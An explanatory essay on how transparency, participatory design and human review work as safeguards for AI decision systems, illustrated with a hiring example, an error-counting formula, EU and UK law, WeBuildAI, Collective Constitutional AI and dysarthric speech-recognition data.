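# Transparency, inclusive design and human involvement as safeguards for deployed AI: what each achieves in practice

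## What the three safeguards are and how to tell whether one works

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a welfare payment or a hospital scan. These systems make mistakes, and the people harmed by them seldom chose the system and often do not know it exists. Three protections for these people recur in laws, technical standards and company policies. Transparency means being open about what the system does, how well it does it and when an organisation uses it. Inclusive design means that developers involve the people a system will affect in decisions about its design and test how well it works for the groups they belong to. Human involvement means that a person who can depart from the system's proposal takes part in the decision.

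Transparency, inclusive design and human involvement are safeguards, meaning arrangements intended to prevent, detect or repair harm from an AI system. Evidence is needed to tell whether a particular safeguard does any of this, because the result depends heavily on how an organisation sets it up.

### The safeguards in a hiring system

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 job applications a year and buys an AI system to rank them. The system scores each application against the vacancy. Applicants above a cut-off get an interview, and the rest are rejected. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system in its own work, and the organisation that built the system is the provider. Each applicant is an affected person, someone the system's output helps to make a decision about, even though applicants never use the software. The employer assigns a recruiter, the reviewer,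 to check the ranking before the letters go out. An override is a decision by the reviewer to invite someone below the cut-off or reject someone above it.

Transparency here serves several groups. The provider should tell the employer how accurate the ranking is and for whom it works badly, so that the employer can decline to buy it or limit its use. The recruiter needs to know what a score means. Applicants need to know that software ranked them and on what grounds, since an applicant is often the only person who can notice that the system counted two years of parental leave as unemployment. More explanation does not always help. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), points out that tools for explaining AI outputs mostly clarify routine decisions and may not expose a system's limits in unusual cases, where a reviewer matters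 most. A coherent explanation can also make a flawed model seem credible.

Inclusive design covers two different activities. The first is participation, which gives affected people a part in decisions about the system, from consultation to a veto. For example, staff representatives might object to a criterion such as commuting distance before the provider builds it in. The EDPS wants workers' representatives and affected communities to have "a seat at the table" for hiring systems, partly because it expects their presence to make the people who later supervise the system more motivated and accountable. The second activity is disaggregated testing, which measures the system's errors separately for each group of people instead of on average. This can reveal that a ranking works well overall but badly for applicants over fifty.

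*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a cross-disciplinary research seminar, distinguishes at least three layers of human oversight. In real-time oversight, people halt or change single outputs. In systemic oversight, they look at many outputs together, which leads to retraining or redesign. In compliance oversight, they enforce legal and contractual duties. The distinction matters in hiring because some faults can't be seen in a single file. A recruiter who reads one application at a time can hardly see that the system ranks women slightly lower overall, while an analyst with a month of data can. When Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring case with their template, they also found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two people who both held the formal title of overseer.

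### Preventing, detecting and repairing

Preventing an error means stopping the system from producing it, which is mainly what inclusive design does. Detecting an error means noticing a wrong output, as when a recruiter checks the outputs before the letters go out. If the recruiter then corrects the output, the applicant never suffers the harm. Repairing an error means putting the matter right after the decision has taken effect, for instance through an appeal that reopens an application and gets the applicant the interview after all.

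Transparency fits this scheme less neatly. A published error rate changes no decision until somebody acts on it, such as a buyer who decides not to buy, an applicant who appeals or a regulator who investigates. Disclosure alone is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard works, and evaluators need to look at what recipients did with the information. The value of detecting an error also depends on what happens next. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring and intervention as separate processes with separate preconditions. To monitor, a reviewer must receive, notice and correctly interpret the relevant information. To intervene, the reviewer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an available action that addresses the problem. A recruiter may see that a ranking is wrong, for example, but not be allowed to change it.

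Human review can also come too late. The EDPS notes that a system that picks out people for arrest and search can harm them before anyone has assessed its output, and releasing them later does not undo the arrest. The EDPS also objects to relying on reviewers to make up for inadequate systems, because organisations that count on human checks may test less thoroughly beforehand. In the hiring case, an employer might skip disaggregated testing because a recruiter looks at everything anyway.

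Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, emphasize whether errors stay visible, contestable, containable and recoverable once a system is part of ordinary work. The paper is a perspective piece without new data, but it adds that an AI system can weaken the arrangements that would have caught its errors, a risk that a simple list of safeguards misses. If the employer's recruiters stop reading applications in full because the ranking is usually fine, after a few years there may be nobody left at the company who could judge the ranking.

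### Reasons that do not depend on catching errors

Someone might want a human involved in a decision even if that human never corrected anything. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (*Better together?*, 2025) reviewed the literature linking human oversight with fairness and found three justifications for oversight, only one of which concerns reducing bias and error.

Accountability is another reason to involve a person. An AI system has no legal personality, so a court cannot hold it liable, deter it or make it compensate a victim. A person who signs off the decision can answer for it. This argument has some force, but it depends more on that person's ability to catch errors than it first appears. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm without the means to prevent it. If the recruiter has half a minute per file and no access to the original application,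 blaming the recruiter deters nothing, because the recruiter could not have done anything differently.

The remaining justification is empathy, meaning attention to a person's circumstances. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that the student has a learning disability or looks after siblings at home, and extends the deadlines. A recruiter who phones an applicant about a four-year gap in employment does something similar. Such a conversation may reveal an error, but it may also be worth having simply as a matter of respect. Even if the outcome is the same, an applicant can reasonably prefer being rejected by a person who listened over being rejected by software.

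Legitimacy and public trust are also among these reasons. People may accept a decision more readily when a person took part in it, and this acceptance is valuable to a public body. But a reviewer who catches nothing can produce the same acceptance, and then affected people trust a protection they do not have. These reasons may well justify a safeguard, but they are not evidence that it reduces errors. An organisation that relies on them should say so instead of describing the reviewer as a safety check.

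### Automation bias

The main reason to doubt that a reviewer will catch errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence or to miss what the system did not flag. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied these situations separately, using automation that gave incorrect advice in one case and failed to give advice in the other. They use "automation bias" only for the response to incorrect advice and connect missing advice with complacency. Much of the policy literature uses "automation bias" for both.

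In the hiring system, incorrect advice is a high score for an unsuitable applicant, whom the recruiter then invites despite a thin CV. Advice is missing when a good applicant is ranked 900th and nobody opens their file. A ranking makes this second failure very easy, because a recruiter who reads only the applications above the cut-off cannot rescue a wrongly rejected applicant, however conscientious the recruiter is.

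The underlying idea predates machine learning and comes from industrial process control. "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) examined what work remains for operators after engineers automate a process. Designers who want to remove the operator still leave behind the tasks they could not work out how to automate, so operators end up with an arbitrary collection of duties and little support for them. Operators must also watch whether the automatic system is working correctly and, if it is not, call someone more experienced or take over themselves. Bainbridge found a more serious irony in this monitoring, in a passage that the EDPS quotes at length. The operator must check the work of a system that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge concluded that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task", because the operator cannot verify in real time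 that the computer follows its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

The employer is in much the same position. It bought the ranking because its recruiters could not read 10,000 applications carefully, but they would have to do that to check the ranking fully.

Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and joined them in one model based on attention. In those studies, complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. This suggests that an employer can make the problem worse without changing the software, by giving the recruiter more to do. It also makes automation bias look less like a personal failing, because a busy person who stops checking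 a usually reliable source is, most of the time, allocating attention sensibly.

Good performance encourages over-reliance. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. Each satisfactory use raises reliance a little, and severe failures may be too rare to bring it back down. Their curve illustrates a hypothesis, not measured data, but the mechanism is plausible. It implies that a trial in the first month of use could make human review look more effective than it will be later.

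At the extreme, the recruiter's signature becomes a formality, and the employer has in effect automated the decision while believing that a person makes it. The EDPS therefore advises deployers to treat a system as though it acted alone wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and to arrange effective oversight accordingly.

### The rules that rely on these safeguards

The EU's AI Act puts all three into law to differing degrees. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 13* requires the provider of a high-risk system, a category that includes systems used in employment, to give deployers information on its accuracy, its limits and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. *Article 14* requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, disregard or override its output, and stop it. It names automation bias but only requires the provider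 to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of this clause, the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

Under Article 50, people must be told that they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious, but the duty does not cover systems that operate only in the background, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. It would normally cover a chatbot that interviews applicants, but not the ranking system. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, with a later date for marking the output of some existing systems. An amending law postponed the high-risk duties for employment systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

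The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted Articles 22A to 22D into the UK's data protection regulation, the UK GDPR, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime built on safeguards. A significant decision made without meaningful human involvement counts as solely automated, and the organisation must then give the affected person information, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request and a way to contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. Human involvement is therefore a remedy for people who face an automated decision, but if it is meaningful from the outset, the decision doesn't count as solely automated and these duties don't apply, which gives an employer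 an interest in claiming that its recruiter's involvement is meaningful.

### Counting the errors that remain

Under Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and the EDPS asks for a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. All three lead to the same test, which compares the number of errors with and without the safeguard. The calculation is simple when a human reviews a yes/no decision.

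Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. Wrong outputs that slip past the reviewer make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all cases. Correct outputs that the reviewer spoils make up (1 − *e*)*f*. Therefore:

**errors after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f***

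Without review, the error rate is *e*. Review lowers it only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, that is, if *e·d* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*. In a yes/no decision, every override either corrects an error or introduces one, so review reduces errors exactly when more than half of all overrides are right.

Suppose that the ranking system puts 5% of the 10,000 applicants on the wrong side of the cut-off. That makes 500 wrong outputs and 9,500 correct ones. Here is what different reviewers would do to them:

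| Reviewer | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Overrides | Errors left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| *d* = 20%, *f* = 1% | 100 | 95 | 195 | 495 |
| *d* = 60%, *f* = 1% | 300 | 95 | 395 | 295 |
| *d* = 20%, *f* ≈ 3.1% | 100 | 295 | 395 | 695 |

If a reviewer checks 10,000 files, 500 of which contain errors, and catches one error in five but spoils one correct file in a hundred, the review corrects 100 errors and introduces 95, a net reduction of five. At three minutes per file, this would take 500 hours, or 100 hours for each error avoided. Raising the detection rate to 60% would increase the net reduction to 205 errors for the same hours.

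The bottom two rows of the table show why an override rate alone can't establish whether review reduces errors. Both reviewers override the system 395 times, just under 4% of cases, so an auditor who looked only at the log would see two equally active reviewers. But one leaves 295 errors and the other leaves 695, which is 195 more than there would be without review. A reviewer who almost never overrides can correct very few errors, but one who overrides often may reduce errors or add to them.

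Because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones, even a small false override rate can add many errors. At *e* = 5%, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one for review to reduce errors. If the provider improves the system until only 1% of outputs are wrong, the required ratio rises to 99. With a poor system that is wrong 20% of the time, it is 4. Better systems are therefore harder to improve by review, which is a numerical version of Bainbridge's irony. Corrêa and colleagues list familiar objections to human oversight, such as over-reliance, shortage of time and lack of knowledge, but still consider the extra layer preferable, at least from a regulator's standpoint. Those objections all concern a low *d*, which on its own would at worst make review a waste of time. Accounting for *f* weakens the case for an extra layer considerably.

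Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for evidence of a fault among many cases without one. In signal detection theory, *d* is the hit rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. Someone who becomes more suspicious of the system will usually raise both, so telling them to "be more critical" may or may not help. Better information, or more time to read it, can raise *d* without raising *f*.

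The formula gives every error the same weight, a simplification that matters in hiring. Suppose that the reviewer in the last row made all 100 corrections in favour of suitable applicants whom the system had rejected, and that all 295 spoiled outputs were interviews for unsuitable people. Total errors went up, but many employers and most applicants would accept 295 wasted interviews to give 100 suitable people a fair chance. An evaluation therefore needs to count wrongful rejections and wrongful invitations separately, and to break both down by group of applicants. The formula also assumes that people agree on what counts as a wrong output. If recruiter and provider disagree about whether a long career break should count against an applicant, they will disagree about which overrides were errors.

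It is also hard to measure *d* and *f*. An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so it cannot tell from its ordinary records which outputs were wrong. It can instead plant cases with known wrong outputs in the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer corrects. It must also include cases with known correct outputs, or the test will give a detection rate but no false override rate.

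### Human alone, AI alone, both together

The AI alone makes 500 errors, and comparing that figure with the number of errors after review shows whether the reviewer helps. To tell whether the AI helps, we also need the error rate of recruiters who judge the same applications by the same standard without seeing the ranking.

Suppose unaided recruiters would get 8% of the decisions wrong, or 800 errors. The worst reviewer in the table leaves 695 errors when working with the system, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that recruiters make 13% fewer errors with its product. But the employer would have only 500 errors if nobody reviewed the AI's ranking. If unaided recruiters would get only 4% wrong, or 400 errors, the reviewer with a 20% detection rate and a 1% false override rate would still improve slightly on the AI alone, with 495 errors against 500, but the employer would have fewer errors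 without the system. A study that reports only the comparison with unaided recruiters, or only the comparison with the AI alone, can therefore make the same arrangement look like a success or a failure.

Gaube and colleagues use the word "synergy" for when a human and AI together do better than either alone. They rank it as the hardest to achieve, above error detection and handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The EDPS lists the belief that human-AI combinations are naturally superior as one of the flawed assumptions of oversight policy. It cites legal scholars who warn that a hybrid can combine human slowness and bias with the machine's inflexibility.

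A pairing of human and AI can still be worth using if it falls short of synergy. Suppose recruiters alone make 800 errors, the AI alone makes 500, and the two together make 600. If the law or the employer's own policy rules out decisions by the AI alone, the pair is still better than the only permitted alternative, which is recruiters alone. The employer should still measure the AI alone, because that shows that the review step is adding 100 errors.

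## Involving affected people in design decisions

The provider's engineers, or the employer who briefs them, usually decide during design whether a long career break should count against an applicant. Participation lets the people affected contribute to that decision, which can prevent errors and also change what counts as an error. How much participation achieves depends on whom the organisation invites, when it involves them, which questions it opens to them and how much power it gives them.

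### Whom to invite, when and on what

In the hiring example, the employer can invite recruiters most easily, because they are on the payroll and will use the software. Applicants are harder to reach, and those the ranking serves worst may already have given up applying. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues coded 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 people who had worked on them. In 74 of the 80 projects, the project leads chose who took part.

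How much affected people can influence a system depends on when they are consulted. According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), participation that starts after the objectives and datasets are in place tends to feel tokenistic and has little power over foundational choices. For example, an employer who consults job applicants after buying a system to rank them can still change the wording of the rejection letters, but not the data behind the scores.

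The questions open to participants matter just as much. The most important is whether to build the system at all. The next is what its goal should be, for example whether the ranking should predict a manager's later ratings or how long a new employee stays. After that comes the trade-off between errors, such as how many wasted interviews the employer will accept to find one more suitable person. People can answer these questions without technical training if someone explains the consequences. Most participation, however, concerns the interface, which usually matters least. All 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues coded let participants shape the user interface. Only eight let them influence the type of model, its inputs, its objective or its decision thresholds, and none let them rule out AI.

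That zero partly reflects how the sample came about. If participants had persuaded the developers not to use AI, there would probably have been no AI system to write a paper about. Such refusals do happen. *Participatory AI* (2025), a comparison of several Scandinavian projects, describes one called Wikinsert, whose participants explicitly rejected automation, so the developers never built the features. In another of its cases, the researchers chose the AI methods themselves and involved participants only in designing the physical and visual interfaces.

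### Being informed, being consulted and deciding

The standard way to describe participants' power predates AI. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, including Model Cities, on which she had advised the federal government. She defined participation as a redistribution of power and arranged eight forms of it on a ladder. Here is what each rung might look like in the hiring system:

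| Rung | Arnstein's category | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Applicants sit on a committee whose purpose is to win their endorsement |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Applicants who complain about the ranking get a course in writing CVs |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | A leaflet explains the ranking and offers no way to reply |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | The employer surveys applicants and then decides alone |
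| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Two hand-picked applicants join a board that can only advise |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | The employer and an applicants' association negotiate the criteria, and neither can change them alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | The association has most of the seats on the board that sets the criteria |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | The association runs the ranking |

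Arnstein saw value in the middle rungs. She thought that informing people could be the most important first step and that consultation was legitimate when combined with other forms of participation. But she objected that neither guarantees that the people in charge will act on what they hear. Consultation can also mislead. In survey after survey, poor mothers put small playgrounds at the top of their wish lists, but most of them did not know what else was on offer. Arnstein suggests that they might have answered differently had they known that free health insurance was possible. Similarly, an employer who asks applicants only about the layout of the application form will learn little about what they want.

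Arnstein's ladder ranks participation by how much power participants have, so a higher rung does not guarantee a more accurate system. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and said that reality might have 150 rungs. Delgado and colleagues reduce the scale to consulting, including, collaborating and owning, and do not treat ownership as the right goal for every project.

Most of the projects they coded were near the consulting end. In 68 of the 80, participants supplied preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those 68 engaged them only once. The interviewees blamed this on deadlines, funding and management targets more than on a lack of conviction. One said "participatory" often meant two hours of involvement, and argued that this was still better than nothing.

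A more recent collection, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), looks very different, but it includes only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, which excludes most of what Arnstein would call tokenism. Of its 131 participatory AI projects, Mushkani classed 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance and only 6 as public consultation. Affected people helped to formulate the problem in 85 of them. He warns against treating the figures as estimates of how common each form is. The collection shows that organisations can share power over AI systems, but it doesn't show that they usually do. *The Right to AI* (2025), a comparison of nine initiatives, found that many put sharing knowledge ahead of sharing power. Despite their different selection rules, the two larger collections both show that participants rarely take part in developing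 the model. Mushkani found that they did so in 9 of the 131 projects.

### WeBuildAI: stakeholders build an allocation rule

One project, at a food charity, did let participants shape the model. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and caterers with organisations that feed people, and volunteers deliver it. Its dispatchers picked the recipients by hand, more than 100 times on a busy day, and often chose convenient ones. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that the charity wanted an algorithm to lighten this work and spread the food more fairly. The decision to automate therefore came from the charity. Participants could settle how to weigh recipients' need against volunteers' driving distance.

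The researchers recruited 23 people from the staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations, and 15 of them completed every individual session over a year. Each participant first chose 40 to 50 times which of two randomly generated recipients should get a donation. Software then fitted a linear model to these choices, giving a weight to each factor, such as travel time, the local poverty rate or the weeks since the last donation. In a later session, participants wrote their own scoring rule using the same factors. Finally, they saw where their two models disagreed and picked the one that represented them better. Ten chose the model learned from their choices and five chose the rule they had written.

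For every donation, each of these personal models votes by ranking all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With *m* recipients, the one in place *k* gets *m* − *k* points, and the recipient with the highest total ranks first. Participants also said how much each group's vote should count. *WeBuildAI* reports that, on average, they gave the charity's staff 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. They gave the staff the most weight largely because the staff knew the whole operation. A dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients with an explanation and makes the final choice.

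Those weights give the staff more power than 46% suggests. Suppose everyone outside the staff ranks three possible recipients A, B, C. With 54% of the votes, they give A 108 points and B 54. If the staff rank the recipients B, C, A, they add 92 points to B and none to A, so B wins by 146 to 108 even though every other group put A first. Participants chose this balance themselves, which gave them real power, but they used it to leave the charity in a strong position.

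When Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on historical donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants also trusted the algorithm and considered it fair, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions. The comparison with dispatchers is better evidence than a satisfaction survey, but it doesn't isolate the effect of participation. The dispatchers were overworked humans, so an algorithm with weights chosen by the researchers alone might also have distributed food more equitably. A test on past donations also can't show how volunteers would respond to the new routes.

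The clients who ate the food had no vote, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that the clients had no experience of the delivery process and that the charity, for privacy reasons, had no contact details for them. Nearly all the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a demographic survey had at least a bachelor's degree. The algorithm may well serve poor neighbourhoods better than the dispatchers did, but the clients did not help define what counts as better.

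### Collective Constitutional AI: a public sample writes principles

A general-purpose chatbot affects a far larger and less clearly defined group of people than Food Rescue, which could list its stakeholders. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked a sample of the American public how a chatbot should behave. The experiment built on Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution.

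In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults representative of the country by age, gender, income and geography, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how the AI should behave and could add their own after at least 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The team kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything a constitution could not bring about, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

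To choose among these, the team used a score called group-aware consensus. An algorithm sorted participants into opinion groups by their voting patterns, which produced two groups. The score multiplies the estimated probabilities that a member of each group agrees with a statement *s*:

**GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)**

The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and gets in, but one with 95% in one group and 70% in the other scores 0.665 and doesn't. The team then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training.

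*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, because no statement could pass with less than 72.3% estimated support in either group. But the groups are clusters of voters with similar opinions, so a minority whose members are spread across both, as disabled people might be, can still lose every vote. The scoring also favours statements that hardly anyone disputes, so the public had least influence on the questions it disagreed about most.

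About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, including accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored almost identically on tests of knowledge and mathematics. On a benchmark for social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the reduction for disability was comparatively large.

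Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the two models. On harmlessness the models differed by 22 points on a chess-style rating scale, just enough for statistical significance, but the paper labels the score "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in its table, so it is unclear which model did better. The public model's answers to opinion polls matched American opinion two to three percentage points less closely than the other model's, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues suspect that it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality, so a model can follow people's wishes while matching their opinions less closely.

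Because the comparison was controlled, it is reasonable to attribute the differences between the models to the new constitution. It is much weaker evidence for the value of participation, because Anthropic's staff could have written a principle about disability themselves, although the fact that they had not counts in the public's favour. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, still described this as an open question for Constitutional AI models. The participants also did not decide how to resolve conflicts between principles, which the team left to the model. On Arnstein's ladder, the exercise is an unusually thorough consultation, since participants supplied the content but the researchers set the question, the cut-off and the final wording.

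### Legitimacy without power

Critics of participatory AI worry that it lends a system legitimacy without giving participants power over it. Arnstein had already described how people in charge can claim to have considered all sides while only some sides benefit. Delgado and colleagues cite a distinction by Sloane and colleagues between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Affected people who label training data, for example, participate through work but may have no say in what the system is for.

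This objection undermines the argument that two hours of participation are always better than none. If the employer holds one workshop with applicants and then cites it against every complaint about the ranking, applicants may be worse off than with no workshop.

One argument for involving affected people is that they know about harms that developers do not see. Arnstein gives an example from Denver, where professional planners assumed that residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed consumer education. The residents explained that these stores also gave credit and were often the only place in the neighbourhood to cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the course and agreed to create credit institutions instead. This was only consultation, the fourth rung on Arnstein's ladder of participation, but it corrected the planners' misdiagnosis.

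People can have useful knowledge without having power, but they then depend on the goodwill of whoever hears it. The Denver planners listened, whereas officials in New Haven presented a finished funding proposal to a mostly hostile crowd of residents, asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, and called this participation. An employer that mainly wants to find faults in its ranking can learn a lot from consulting applicants, but consultation does very little to protect applicants from an employer that would prefer not to know about those faults. Testing on representative data can find some of the same faults without consulting anyone, but it can't reveal that the system has the wrong goal.

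### How an outsider can tell

Auditors and applicants' groups outside a project cannot observe goodwill, so they need a written record of participation. Mushkani proposes that this record state at least the stage of the project, the groups involved, the decisions they influenced and the mechanism that turned their input into decisions.

The simplest evidence that participants changed a design is a record of the plan before they saw it, their objection, and the plan afterwards. In Philadelphia, residents rewrote the section on citizen participation in the city's Model Cities application, replacing a weak advisory role with shared power, and the city submitted their text word for word. The record should also list the proposals the developer turned down, with reasons. Huang and colleagues published their anonymised data and the code they used to create the constitution, so critics can check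 the selection.

A recorded refusal is stronger evidence that an organisation wanted more than approval, because one that only wants approval has little reason to give people a chance to refuse. Wikinsert's participants turned down automation, and the developers complied. People can also refuse by staying away, and *Power to the People?* (2022) points out that abstaining can be a form of participation. An organisation should therefore record who declined its invitation and why, as well as how many people took part.

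Participants' funding indicates whether they can disagree competently. Lee and colleagues paid their participants $10 an hour, which compensated them for their time but did not buy independent advice. The Philadelphia residents' organisation had more than $20,000 a month, enough to pay its own planners and community organisers. Applicants who want to dispute a provider's accuracy figures would similarly need a statistician who doesn't work for the provider.

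The power to stop a project is the hardest form of involvement to fake. The Philadelphia organisation held five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, so it could be outvoted, but no plan could go to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. Even then, federal law gave the council the final say. An advisory body, such as the participation council that Amsterdam consulted about its welfare-fraud model, can object but cannot block anything. An outsider should ask who can halt the system, at what point and on what grounds, and whether anyone has done so.

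## Building and testing a system for all the groups it will affect

Consulting applicants can reveal that a ranking has the wrong goal, but the provider has to measure errors for each group to find out whether the ranking works equally well for all of them. Suppose applicants record a spoken answer, which software transcribes and scores. The software misjudges 20% of applicants with a speech impairment and 5% of the others. If applicants with a speech impairment make up 2% of the total, the overall error rate is 5.3%, and hardly anyone would notice the difference from 5%.

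### Why a system fails one group

The training data may contain too few examples of impaired speech. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error, and a small group of speakers contributes little to that total, so the model can fit everyone else well and still be bad at impaired speech.

A measurement may also be less accurate for the group. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood from how much red and infrared light passes through a finger. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the reading can be too high for people with dark skin. An AI system that uses these readings will have the same error in its input. Collecting more of them doesn't help, because they are all wrong in the same direction.

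What a system predicts may also mean something different for one group. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It used the predicted cost of treating a patient to estimate how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of the patients picked from 17.7% to 46.5%. An employer runs the same risk if its ranking system predicts managers' ratings and managers underrate some employees.

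### Collecting the missing recordings

Speech recognition is a fairly clean test of whether better data helps. According to *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025), the lowest error rates for dysarthric speech, which is impaired by weak or poorly controlled muscles, fell by a factor of three between 2008 and 2023. Those for other speakers fell by a factor of five, so the relative gap grew by two-thirds. One main cause was a lack of data. The largest public English collection suitable for repeatable tests held 22 hours of speech from 16 people.

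The Speech Accessibility Project set out to fix this by recording people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and stroke. *Fine-Tuning Automatic Speech Recognition for People with Parkinson's* (2024) describes the project's first release, which covered 253 people with Parkinson's, 42 of them reserved for testing. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues reported in 2024 that a standard recogniser got 3.4% of words wrong for typical speakers and 36.3% wrong for the test speakers. After further training on the project's recordings, the error rate for the test speakers fell to 23.7%. None of the test speakers were in the training data, so the improvement should carry over to new users with Parkinson's, though they would still face about seven times as many errors as typical speakers.

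The collection has since grown to 959 speakers, according to *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), but some groups remain small within it. *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts* (2025) reports that people with Parkinson's supplied about 74% of the data in the November 2024 release, and people who had had a stroke about 2%. The intelligibility ratings are also heavily skewed towards minimal impairment, according to *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026). *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) found that errors rise with severity, particularly in spontaneous speech. An average across all disabled speakers, like an average across all users, can therefore hide poor results for a particular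 group.

If collecting more data is too expensive, developers can give the few existing records from a small group more weight in training, as Amsterdam did for its welfare-fraud model. However, this adds no information about the people who are missing from the data.

Organisations may prefer to focus on the programmers instead of the data, by raising their awareness of bias or hiring a more diverse team. *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment that compared these approaches. About 400 AI engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability. The researchers randomly varied what the engineers received, including representative or skewed training data, a simple reminder about bias and technical advice. They checked 8.2 million predictions against the test scores of 20,000 people.

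Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data, which a reminder does not fix. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. Women and members of minorities did not write less biased code than other engineers. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups cancelled out some of those errors. This supports having diverse teams, but only if the organisation combines their models. The experiment covered a single prediction task with a known right answer, so it provides little evidence about whether a diverse team would choose a better goal.

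### How many people a group test needs

Disaggregated testing needs enough people in each group. If the true error rate is *p* and the test covers *n* randomly chosen people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

**margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)**

To estimate a 5% error rate to within 2 percentage points, the provider needs about 456 people (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02²) from every group, however small the group's share of the population.

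A random test set of 10,000 people is large enough to estimate the overall error rate, with a margin of 0.4 points. But a group that makes up 2% of the population contributes only 200 people, which gives a margin of about 3 points. If the observed error rate for that group is 5%, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes 456 people from the group. Random sampling would require 22,800 people to reach that number, so recruiting from the group directly is much cheaper.

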